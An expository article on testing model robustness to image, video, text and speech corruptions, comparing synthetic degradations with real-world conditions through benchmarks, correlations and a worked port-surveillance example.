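Saxena and colleagues report an mCE of 62.9% for Qwen3-VL-30B on MMBench. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported 62.2% for ResNeXt-101 in 2019. The two figures are not comparable, because Saxena and colleagues used different questions and corruptions and a different baseline.

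### Severity levels and measured damage

A severity level is a position in a list of settings that a programmer chose. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) show that these numbers have little in common. They collected 59 image-damaging functions from three earlier projects and classified each by the stage where the damage mainly arises and by its main visible effect. The stages are the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing and compression, and the later transfer of data. The visible effects include noise, blur, wrong colours and an obstructed view.

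The two labels separate faults that look alike. An image may be blurred because the lens is out of focus, the camera moved during the exposure, or the camera's software smoothed away the noise. The port would fix the first with a new focus motor, the second with a stiffer mast, and the third with a software setting. A model that copes with one kind of blur may also fail on another.

Becker and colleagues then measured how much each function changes images from COCO, a standard detection dataset. One of their measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, with 0 for no difference. Some of the results are:

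| Function and its origin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C family | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality research | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet-C family | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Elastic stretching, ImageNet-C family | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

The two functions called "Gaussian blur" come from different projects, and severity 3 in one does about as much damage as severity 1 in the other. Elastic stretching does more damage at severity 2 than at severity 5. Five of the functions from image-quality research, including colour shift and impulse noise, produced no measurable change at any level. Any model would pass those five tests perfectly, so a tester who never looked at the images might report the model as robust.

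Becker and colleagues point out that the measured damage to an image doesn't show how hard the image is for a model. Their second measure, PSNR, compares images pixel by pixel in decibels, and a fall of 10 dB means the mean squared difference has grown tenfold. At severity 3, the brightness function gives a PSNR of 12.9 dB and defocus blur gives 22.2 dB, so brightness changes the pixels far more. But in Chen and colleagues' segmentation tests, brightness lowered DINOv3's score by about 1 point and defocus blur lowered it by more than 8, averaged over the five severities. The measurements are useful for checking that severities rise in order and for comparing two versions of one effect, but finding out how an effect changes a model's accuracy requires running the model.

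### Pixel filters and simulated cameras

Most ImageNet-C corruptions are pixel-level filters, which change the stored image without modelling the scene or the camera. Its fog is a randomly generated cloud pattern laid over the picture. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, and the standard formula for haze takes this into account:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

$J$ is the colour of an object in clear air, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object, and $\beta$ is roughly 3.9 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 1 km, a boat 200 metres away keeps about 46% of its contrast and a boat 800 metres away keeps about 4%, so adding fog uniformly across the whole picture can't reproduce the contrast of both boats.

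NRTK, Kitware's toolkit, groups its simulations by when the damage occurs. Pre-sensor models change the scene before the camera records it, in-sensor models add effects such as noise and blur, and post-sensor models apply compression and other later processing. To simulate the camera, NRTK uses pyBSM, an open-source library that models how light travels to the sensor and how the sensor records it. The user can set the focal length, the aperture (the opening that admits light), the pixel pitch (the distance between neighbouring pixels) and the quantum efficiency (the share of arriving photons that the sensor converts into electrical signal).

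These settings have predictable effects. One pixel covers a width of scene equal to the pixel pitch times the distance, divided by the focal length. In an invented example, a camera with a pixel pitch of 5 micrometres and a focal length of 50 mm covers 10 cm per pixel at a distance of 1 km, so a 3-metre boat is 30 pixels long. With a 25 mm lens, the boat would be 15 pixels long.

Suppose the port closes the aperture from 10 mm to 2.5 mm, which lets in one-sixteenth as much light. If each pixel previously received 3,200 photons and the quantum efficiency is 50%, its signal falls from 1,600 electrons to 100. The random variation in such a count is about its square root, so the signal drops from 40 times the noise to 10 times. Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening, also increases, widening the image of a distant lamp from about 7 micrometres to 27, or from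 just over one pixel to more than five. Closing the aperture therefore makes the picture both noisier and blurrier, a combination that a tester who applies one filter at a time would miss.

Physics-based simulation also lets the tester state severity in units that the port already records, such as metres of visibility. But the original photograph already contains the blur and noise of the camera that took it, so a simulation can imitate a worse camera but not a better one. The result also depends on the user's settings. NRTK describes its perturbations as approximations and recommends presenting the results as indications of sensitivity. How well they agree with real footage is a separate question. Pixel filters are still a sensible first step because they are fast and need no camera data. NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* has worked examples of the more realistic effects, including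 haze, water droplets, camera jitter, atmospheric turbulence and lens flare.

### Reading robustness curves

A gradual decline is the easiest curve to use because the tester can estimate performance between the tested points, and the port can choose the visibility below which it stops relying on the alarm.

A sudden drop, like model B's between severities 3 and 4, needs more testing because five severities show only that the model fails somewhere in that gap. The tester can try the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the drop. Four such steps narrow a gap of 1,000 metres of visibility to about 60. The port should then use the model only when visibility is well above the point of failure, since near that point a small change in the weather could make the model fail.

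A plateau usually means that the model can no longer get useful information from the image. The score should then be close to chance or, for a model that also reads text, close to its score without images. If the curve levels off well above this level, the model may be using a clue that the corruption left intact, such as the colour of the water around the boats.

When performance falls and then rises again as severity increases, the first thing to check is the severity scale. Elastic stretching would produce this pattern even in an ordinary model. The second possible explanation is chance. Saxena and colleagues found many cases where a higher severity did less harm, and argued that fixed random seeds rule out sampling variance. But a fixed seed only makes the corruption repeatable, and the scores still depend on which 869 MMBench questions they drew. If 5% of the answers change between two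 severities, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so many small reversals could be luck. Their average result for glass blur, which did the most harm at its lowest severity on both question sets, is less likely to be due to chance. If scale and chance are both ruled out, the model may have overfitted to particular conditions.

When the curves of two models cross, neither is better overall. Models A and B cross between severities 3 and 4, so the choice depends on how often the port meets each severity and how serious a missed boat is there. A difference can also be real but too small to matter. Chen and colleagues' method for improving DINOv3 raises its corrupted detection score by 0.085 points (95% interval 0.057 to 0.114) but takes nearly twice as long to run, so few users would want it.

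### Combining effects in the right order

A tester who combines corruptions should apply them in the order they occur when a real camera takes a picture. Light passes through the fog and then the lens, the sensor adds noise, and the camera's software processes and compresses the result.

Reversing the order of two corruptions can change the outcome a lot. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels, and the lens blur averages each pixel with its eight neighbours. If the tester adds the noise first and then blurs, the averaging cuts the noise to 10. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the noise stays at 30. Adding the noise first therefore makes the test too easy. Becker and colleagues advise testers to always report the order they used.

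Resizing causes the same problem. Many models shrink their input by averaging pixels together. If a tester adds noise to a frame 3,840 pixels wide and the model reduces it to 640, each new pixel averages about 36 old ones and the noise falls to a sixth. Adding noise before shrinking is correct if the port's cameras record frames 3,840 pixels wide. In that case, adding the same noise after shrinking makes it six times too strong.

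Compression is easy to overlook because programs often apply it when saving a file. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noise test includes a little compression too. Anyone who regenerates the corruptions in memory without this compression may get slightly different scores.

### Video

Testing a model on separate video frames misses faults that develop over time. Becker and colleagues list several, including flickering light, autofocus that keeps readjusting, ghost images from noise reduction and dropped frames, although their experiments use single frames.

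Even small changes between frames can make a model's output unstable. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second dataset, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly at each step. They measured the flip probability, the chance that the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. For the network ResNet-18, it was 15.6% when the image slowly changed size, or nearly five changed answers over 30 steps. The measure needs no labels, but a model that always gives the same answer would score perfectly, so the tester should also report accuracy.

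Simulated damage must also last for a realistic time. Sensor noise changes in every frame, but a water drop stays on the lens for seconds or minutes. Suppose a random scatter of drops has a 50% chance of hiding a boat. If the program scatters new drops in every frame, the chance that the boat stays hidden for ten frames is about 0.1%, so an alarm that needs only one clear view will almost always go off. If the drops stay where they are, the boat has a 50% chance of staying hidden for all ten frames.

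### Mistakes that spoil a test

Corruption can remove the information needed to label an image correctly. If a simulated water drop covers the only boat in the picture, no model could find the boat, so the error is not evidence about the model's quality. People can check for this by labeling a sample of the corrupted images without seeing the originals. The port should still count images with hidden boats when it estimates how many boats the system will miss, because a boat behind a water drop can still drift into the ferry's path. The port therefore needs one score for all images and another for those that people could still label correctly.

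Corruption can also change the right answer while the stored label stays the same. Becker and colleagues warn that elastic stretching moves objects away from their labelled boxes, so a detector is penalised for correctly placed boxes. Chen and colleagues kept the original labels for every corruption, which may have lowered some of their segmentation scores, including the one for zoom blur. Saxena and colleagues left the questions unchanged when they mirrored images or inverted the colours, so a correct answer to "what is on the left?" or "what colour is the car?" would count as an error. This may explain part of their models' 6.9-point drop under mirroring and 10.1-point drop under inversion.

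Including severities outside the operating profile also distorts an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich's five levels range from barely visible to severe, so a port whose cameras never encounter corruption above level 2 should average only the results for levels 1 and 2.

Training on the test's corruptions makes a model look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage it, and cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. They supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) so that researchers can tune a model without using the main 15. Keeping test corruptions out of training is hard with current models. DINOv3's developers trained it on 1.7 billion images, which almost certainly include plenty of fog, blur and JPEG compression. If the port expects fog, it can train on fog, but it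 should test the model on real fog or fog from a different simulator, so that the model can't pass by recognising one program's version of it.

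## Whether simulated corruption predicts performance in the field

Suppose the port tests models in simulated fog to learn how they will perform in real fog. The simulation might predict how much accuracy a model will lose, which of several models will do best, or how a model will fail, for example by missing distant boats or by raising false alarms about waves. It can get one of these right and still get the others wrong. If two models that are equally accurate in clear weather lose 10 and 20 points in simulated fog but 5 and 10 points in real fog (invented numbers), the port would buy the better model but expect twice the real loss.

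### Video models in simulated and real weather

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 openly available video models with multiple-choice questions about videos with simulated damage and real driving clips recorded in bad conditions. The synthetic set has 10,841 samples with three questions each. It applies four corruptions (rain, snow, darkness and fog) to driving videos and eight others, such as a wet lens, defocus and transmission errors, to videos of daily life, each at one fixed strength. The real set has 572 clips and 1,716 questions, with 190 clips in rain, 109 in snow, 153 at night, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions.

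Several models changed places between the two sets. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, first in the simulated condition and then in the real one:

| Model | Rain | Snow | Darkness | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.8 / 69.6 | 68.8 / 72.5 | 74.7 / 73.2 | 73.1 / 82.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 70.0 / 69.5 | 68.5 / 71.3 | 71.3 / 73.4 | 72.1 / 82.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 65.2 / 77.0 | 65.4 / 77.7 | 67.9 / 80.2 | 66.1 / 87.3 |
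| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | 64.3 / 67.9 | 62.5 / 67.6 | 65.3 / 69.3 | 63.3 / 74.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 60.8 / 74.2 | 58.8 / 71.9 | 63.1 / 74.3 | 62.7 / 86.3 |

Gemma beats the larger Cosmos model by 3.4 to 7.0 points in every simulated condition but loses to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in every real one. InternVL shows the same reversal, as does MiniCPM against the smaller Cosmos model, although MiniCPM's lead in simulated fog is too small to mean much. The real results are unlikely to be due to chance. Over all the real clips, the larger Cosmos model leads Gemma by 6.3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points even if the three questions about each clip count as one.

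The simulated and real sets use different source videos and different questions, as He and colleagues point out, so the difference in results does not necessarily mean that the simulated weather was unrealistic. Gemma already led Cosmos by about 3 points on the undamaged versions of the synthetic driving videos, and the corruption widened the lead by less than 3 more. The total swing between the simulated and real sets is about 12 points. Most of it must therefore come from the change of videos and questions, or from real weather harming Gemma much more than it harms Cosmos. Clear-weather clips from the same sources as the real set, with questions written in the same way, could separate these explanations, but the benchmark has no such clips.

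Despite these reversals, the overall rankings are fairly similar. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Calculated from the published scores of all 23 models, the correlation between simulated driving conditions and the real clips is about 0.87. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model in simulation, scored only 1 point below the best model on real footage. But large models tend to do better on everything, and scores on the undamaged driving videos predict the real ranking equally well, also at about 0.87, so adding the corruption didn't improve the prediction.

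GRAPE-Bench can't show whether simulated corruption predicts the size of the loss in real conditions, because it has no clear-weather baseline for calculating the real loss. On the synthetic set, the models lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points overall. The average loss was 20.1 points for dirty or obstructed glass and 4.4 for transmission errors. The raw scores also differ, with Qwen3.5-9B scoring 70.0% in simulated fog and 84.0% in real fog.

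Simulated corruption may still be useful for training. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 31,000 questions about corrupted videos, and the model's accuracy on the real clips rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points in rain and 2.8 in fog. None of their training recipes used undamaged videos as input, so part of the gain may come from practice with this kind of question. Accuracy on the easier questions improved mostly within the first 3,000 training examples, which would fit that explanation.

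Training a model on a simulation also makes its scores on that simulation less informative about real performance. Two versions of the model, trained for the same time but with different step sizes, scored 87.3% and 87.4% on synthetic questions held back from training. On the real clips they scored 81.8% and 75.0%, the second of which is below the original model's score.

### Street scenes and the effect of clean accuracy

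Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a closer comparison because the task and the type of scene stayed the same. They took about 26 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded in ordinary weather in and around Germany. They scored each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and again on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores, which is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising straight line:

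| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall agreement is strong, but given the last two rows, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they infer from it that researchers needn't photograph real bad weather. ImageNet-C's brightness function makes images lighter, so it isn't a plausible imitation of night, and its simulated fog doesn't thicken with distance. The individual figures are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.65, so frost's apparent advantage over simulated fog as a stand-in for real fog could be partly luck.

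A simulation doesn't seem to need to look realistic to be predictive. The simulated snow looked unlike real snow to a human observer, yet it had the highest correlation. A realistic appearance also isn't enough by itself. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a panel of vision-language models accepted 92.5% of the best synthetic snow images and 91.7% of real ones, but a detector may depend on details that didn't affect the panel's verdict.

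A correlation between raw scores can also make a simulation look more useful than it is, because a model that is better on clean images will usually be better on damaged ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by calculating what they called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

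Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually reach. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one, a second scores 90% and 76%, and ordinary models with those standard accuracies score 70% and 82% on the shifted set. The first model's effective robustness is then +5 points and the second's is −6. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted set, so a buyer might reasonably prefer it.

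Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Clean accuracy alone predicted accuracy on new collections of photographs very well, while effective robustness to simulated damage carried over to those photographs weakly or not at all. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception to the general lack of robustness, but the best such models gained only about 1 to 2 points, and some models trained on far more data gained nothing. This was discouraging for ImageNet-C, but the natural shifts were mostly new photographs and neighbouring video frames, and there is no obvious reason why resistance to blur should help a model recognise a chair photographed from an odd angle.

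Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reported that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and cited earlier evidence that resistance to synthetic blur predicts resistance to real blur. Agnihotri and colleagues then found that scores on simulated and real snow correlate. This doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because the snow correlations use raw scores, which also reflect clean accuracy. The port needs to know whether the simulated fog test ranks the candidate models better than their clear-weather scores do.

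### Losing track or drifting off course

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy and ranking. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) also examines how systems fail. It studies simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a program estimates a camera's path while building a map of its surroundings. The paper tests three systems on 115 corrupted versions of one driving route. ORB-SLAM2 tracks distinctive points that it finds with hand-written rules, while DPVO and DROID-SLAM use neural networks to match parts of successive images.

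ORB-SLAM2 produced a usable path in only 62 of 101 recorded attempts on corrupted video. The two learned systems produced one every time, but under the more realistic effects the path was often off by more than 100 metres. A vehicle can switch to another sensor when it loses tracking, but a smooth, wrong path gives it no warning, so a safety engineer would need to know which failure to expect. In real weather, Thomas and colleagues compared only the accuracy of the two learned systems, so their results don't show whether ORB-SLAM2 would lose track as often in real rain.

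The type of simulation changed which learned system looked better. With simple pixel filters, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that took account of the scene's geometry, DROID-SLAM won all 33, and it won 14 of 15 when two effects were combined. Thomas and colleagues then checked the combined effects against real drives:

| Simulated | Real | Better system in simulation | Better system in reality |
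|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and low contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Fog and low contrast | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Changed brightness and contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

Two matches out of three is weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce at least two matches half the time. Each real condition also comes from a single drive on a different route from the simulated one, and the order of the learned systems changed between routes even in clean video. The reversal between simple filters and geometric effects is more convincing because both used the same underlying drive. Thomas and colleagues recommend starting with simple filters to find weaknesses, then using geometric simulation, and finishing with real recordings.

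### What NRTK's developers claim

Kitware gives similar advice about its own toolkit, NRTK. According to *Validation and Trust*, last updated in February 2026, the developers had verified that NRTK's functions compute what they should, reject invalid settings and give the same output for the same seed. Comparison with real degraded images, benchmarking on real-world data and independent validation were still in progress. The completed checks are necessary, but code that passes them can still simulate fog poorly.

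The developers recommend NRTK for early screening, finding possible failure modes, testing sensitivity to a parameter and comparing the robustness of models. For safety-critical systems and final deployment decisions, they tell users to add data representative of the intended use. They advise against using it as the only source of validation, for regulatory certification, or for precise predictions of real-world performance. Given the reversals above, comparisons between models also need a check against field data, at least when the choice is close.

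### Checking a simulation on a small field sample

The port can make such a check with a few hundred labelled images from its own cameras, some taken in clear weather and some in real fog. It should apply the simulated fog to the clear images. Both sets of foggy images then come from the same site and cameras, which avoids the main weakness of the GRAPE-Bench comparison. Before adjusting the simulation, the port should also set aside half of the real foggy images for the check, because tuning and checking on the same images will make the agreement look better than it is.

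**Matching the image statistics.** The port picks measurements that differ between its clear and foggy images, such as contrast and sharpness, and adjusts the simulation until its output falls within the range of the real foggy images. *CrowdCC* (2026) used this approach for rain and snow, keeping selected statistics between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real-weather images, but warns that matching them doesn't show whether rankings carry over to real conditions. The port can also check the simulation against fixed objects at the berth. The haze formula gives the share of clear-day contrast that a near post and a far one should each keep at the recorded visibility. If the simulation gets the near post right but leaves the far one with too much contrast, it is handling distance incorrectly.

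The contents of the images also need to match. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, compared real drone images with synthetic ones across five uses and found too few small targets in the synthetic sets. At the port, yachts may stay in harbour on foggy days while fishing boats go out, so the comparison should use boats of similar size and distance.

**Compare the losses.** Write $A_{\text{clear}}$, $A_{\text{sim}}$ and $A_{\text{fog}}$ for the model's accuracy on the clear images, the same images with simulated fog, and the real foggy images. The error in the predicted loss is

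$$(A_{\text{clear}}-A_{\text{sim}})-(A_{\text{clear}}-A_{\text{fog}})=A_{\text{fog}}-A_{\text{sim}}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 92% on clear images, 80% in simulated fog and 72% in real fog. The simulation predicts a loss of 12 points, but the real loss is 20. With 150 independent images in each foggy set, the 95% margin of error on the 8-point difference is nearly 10 points, so the simulation could still be accurate. With 600 in each set, the margin is about 5 points, and the port could conclude that its simulated fog is too mild.

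Zhi and colleagues describe a useful method for checking whether synthetic corruption ranks models in the same order as real corruption. For each pair of models, the tester draws images at random with replacement, calculates the difference between the two models' scores on that draw, and repeats this 10,000 times to get a 95% interval. The tester does this separately for the real and synthetic sets. If both intervals exclude zero, the simulation has preserved the pair's order when the differences have the same sign and reversed it when they have opposite signs. If either interval includes zero, the pair is unresolved.

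Zhi and colleagues tried the method on four systems that look for road debris, using 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, but the same system ranked first on both sets, and no pair of systems showed a statistically supported reversal in order. With only 76 real images, the test could easily have missed a modest reversal. In a separate comparison of four traffic detectors, all four scored higher on synthetic images, the top-ranked detector changed, and three of the six pairs reversed order. They calculated no uncertainty intervals for this comparison.

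The port should also rank its models by their clear-weather scores. If that ranking matches the real-fog ranking as well as the simulated-fog ranking does, the simulation isn't helping the port choose a model. With only a few models, rankings can easily agree by chance, since a random ordering of three models matches the true order one time in six.

The port can use the same images to check roughly how the models fail in simulated and real fog. It can count missed boats at each distance, false alarms, and cases where the model returns nothing. If the models mostly miss boats in simulated fog but mostly raise false alarms in real fog, extra lookouts chosen because of the simulation may be the wrong safeguard.

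The port has to do all of this separately for each condition, because a good match in snow is little evidence of a good match in darkness. If the simulation fails the check, or there are too few real images to tell, the port can still use the simulation to look for weaknesses, but it shouldn't use the simulated score to decide whether a model has met its pass mark.

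## Testing text, speech, tables and other sensor data

Mild blur rarely changes the correct label of a photograph, but adding one character to a text can change the correct answer, as when "berth 6" becomes "berth 16". For each new type of data, testers have to work out which changes preserve the correct answer, how to measure their strength, and where to find realistic examples.

| Data | Changes that usually keep the right answer | Measure of severity | Source of realistic examples |
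|---|---|---|---|
| Text | paraphrase, layout, typing errors outside names and numbers | share of characters or words changed | message logs, scanned forms |
| Speech | noise, echo, accent, phone compression | signal-to-noise ratio, reverberation time, bit rate | recordings from the site |
| Tables and time series | missing entries, late records, slow drift | share missing, delay in minutes, offset in physical units | outage and maintenance logs |
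| Infrared, radar, lidar | faults of that particular sensor | temperature contrast, share of false or missing echoes | raw sensor recordings |

Suppose the port also has a language model that reads messages from boat crews and decides whether to alert the ferry.

### Invariance and directional tests

An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and counts how often the answer changes. For example, "Yacht adrift 200 m off the berth, engine dead" and "engine's gone, we're drifting about 200 metres from the berth" should both produce an alert. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Changing the distance to 2 km shouldn't raise the model's urgency score, and changing "adrift" to "moored" should remove the alert.

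Neither test needs labelled messages. As with the flip probability for video, a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, but directional tests would detect it. The port still needs some labelled messages to measure accuracy.

Even simple invariance tests can find faults. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) describes asking seven language models whether an item such as "North" belongs to a set such as North, South, West and East, then reordering the set. Each model's overall accuracy was fairly high, but only a few phrasings of the question got a correct answer every time from all seven.

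### Typing errors, scans and dialect

Testers can measure typing errors as the share of characters changed, but even a small share can affect many words. If 5% of characters are wrong at random, a five-letter word has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of being correct, so nearly a quarter of such words contain an error.

A realistic test uses the errors that people and scanning software make, rather than random letters. People hit neighbouring keys, double letters and accept bad autocorrections, while scanning software confuses similar shapes, reading "rn" as "m" or the letter O as zero. The port can copy typing errors from its message logs. For scanning errors, it can print some messages, scan them at the resolution its office uses and run the office's own software on the scans. An error in a name, a number or the word "not" may change what a message means, so a person should check that the labels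 are still correct on a sample of the damaged messages.

Dialect is normal language variation rather than corruption, and it has no severity scale. Software that rewrites standard English into a dialect may produce a caricature, so it is better to ask speakers of the dialect to write the test messages. It is also better to score each group separately. Robustness Gym, a toolkit from Salesforce and two American universities, supports this kind of test on subpopulations, as well as tests with transformed inputs, separate evaluation sets and attacks. VentureBeat reported that a team at a large technology company used it to test a sentiment model on 172 slices of data and found performance drops of up to 18% on 16 of them. Malicious prompts, which are written to mislead the model, need the tests for deliberate attacks.

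### Wording and prompt format

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 language models on paraphrased questions from four datasets. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to reject changes of meaning. These are some of their results, in per cent, on 989 school-level maths problems from the dataset GSM8K:

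| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Mean accuracy, all wordings | Accuracy of the majority answer | Problems with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 92.4 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.8 | 71.4 | 74.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 47.6 |

Average accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points, but whether GPT-4.1 answered correctly depended on the wording for 15% of the problems. The average understates this effect because some answers change from right to wrong while others change from wrong to right.

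Some of the instability may come from the paraphrases themselves. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of the paraphrase pairs they checked were exactly equivalent. If 2–8% of paraphrases are faulty, a set of five, for example, has a 10–34% chance of containing at least one faulty paraphrase. Mean accuracy on GSM8K also fell by a similar amount for strong and weak models, as one would expect if a few paraphrases had lost a number needed to solve the problem. However, Faghih and colleagues found that stricter validation didn't change their conclusions.

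Their results on factual questions need more careful reading because they use a third label, "not attempted". For Qwen-3 1.7B, the label for the original wording differed from the majority label across wordings on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The model was right on only about 1% of the questions, so nearly all these changes must have been between wrong answers and refusals to answer. The models tested are no longer current. Larger models and those that reasoned at length were more consistent, so today's best models may do better.

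Changing the format of a prompt can have much larger effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Sclar and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with separators, capitals and spacing. Across 320 formats and 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 6.4 points, but the largest was 56. *Promptception* (2025) found that effects were also typically small but occasionally large in models that read images as well as text. Within a typical group of similar prompts, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.8. However, rewording the request for an answer format changed some commercial models' accuracy by up to 15%. Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a careless student lowered its accuracy by 40%, but that prompt arguably asks for worse answers, so it isn't an invariance test.

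Researchers disagree about whether wording also changes how models rank. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the ranking. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models scored lower on paraphrased questions, but according to Faghih and colleagues the rankings stayed largely the same. The results probably differ because the 20-model study reworded the instructions, which affects every question in the same way, whereas rewording each question separately produces many small effects that partly cancel out.

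A test with one prompt can't estimate the spread between prompts. If $K$ prompts give accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_K$ with mean $\bar a$, the usual estimate of their standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

The sample standard deviation across prompts is undefined for a single prompt, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. More test questions make the score for that prompt more precise but give no information about other prompts, and rerunning the same prompt measures only the variation caused by the model's random sampling. Suppose five prompts score 88%, 91%, 84%, 90% and 87% (invented figures). The standard deviation is 2.7 points, but a tester who tried only the second prompt would report 91%, with no sign that other prompts give different scores.

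Ten prompts give a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value if the scores are roughly normal. The gap between the best and worst scores is a poor substitute because it grows with the number of prompts. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 prompts and 5.8 with 320. Published gaps are therefore hard to compare unless researchers state how many prompts they tried. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends publishing the exact template, the model's settings, the order of the questions and the rule for combining scores.

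If the port's developers settle on one prompt before release, the model's accuracy in use will depend on that prompt, not on how the model performs on average across many prompts. Crews will still word each message differently, so most of the test variants should change the messages. The port needs to vary the prompt when it compares models, and it should repeat the test whenever somebody edits the prompt.

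### Speech

For background noise, severity is usually the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

$P$ is the average power, the mean of the squared sample values. Suppose a radio call has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.10 and a recording of the ferry's engine has one of 0.02. The power ratio is (0.10/0.02)² = 25, so mixing them unchanged gives an SNR of about 14 dB. For a test at 5 dB, the ratio must be 10^0.5, or 3.16. The noise amplitude must therefore be 0.10/√3.16, or 0.056, so the tester multiplies the engine recording by 2.8.

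Pauses can distort this calculation. If half the call is silence, averaging over the whole clip halves the measured speech power. A signal-to-noise ratio set to 5 dB is then really 8 dB while the person is talking, which makes the test too easy. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the ratio only where a detector finds speech.

Researchers recorded 15 people in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the recordings would sound across furnished rooms with background noise. The usual score is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words and divides by the number of words spoken. For the 15 leading speech recognisers on their leaderboard, it averaged 4.4% close to the microphone. In the simulated rooms, it averaged 10.1% at signal-to-noise ratios of 14 dB or more, 20.5% at 8–12 dB and 41.3% at 6 dB or less. Close to the microphone, the 15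 scores were within 1.6 percentage points of each other, but at the lowest ratios they ranged from 28.4% to 57.0%. One small model, Whisper-tiny, reached 137% because it invented whole sentences during the noise.

The kind of noise matters as well as its level. *Oído* (2026) reports tests of small speech recognisers with two kinds of noise, both at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. Car noise raised the word error rate by less than 0.3 points, while cafeteria noise, which contains other voices, raised it by 4.7 to 6.0 points. The port should therefore add noise from its own engines, wind and radio chatter to the test audio.

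Reverberation is the echo from walls and furniture. It is usually measured by RT60, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB after its source stops. To simulate it, a tester can record a room's response to a short test sound and convolve clean speech with that response. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses three RT60 ranges, 0.2–0.4, 0.45–0.7 and 0.85–1.3 seconds, alongside noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB. Even light reverberation can harm speech recognition as much as fairly strong noise. In tests of the memory assistant *REMORA* (2026), the word error rate was 10.0% with an RT60 of 0.35 seconds and 9.3% with noise at 10 dB.

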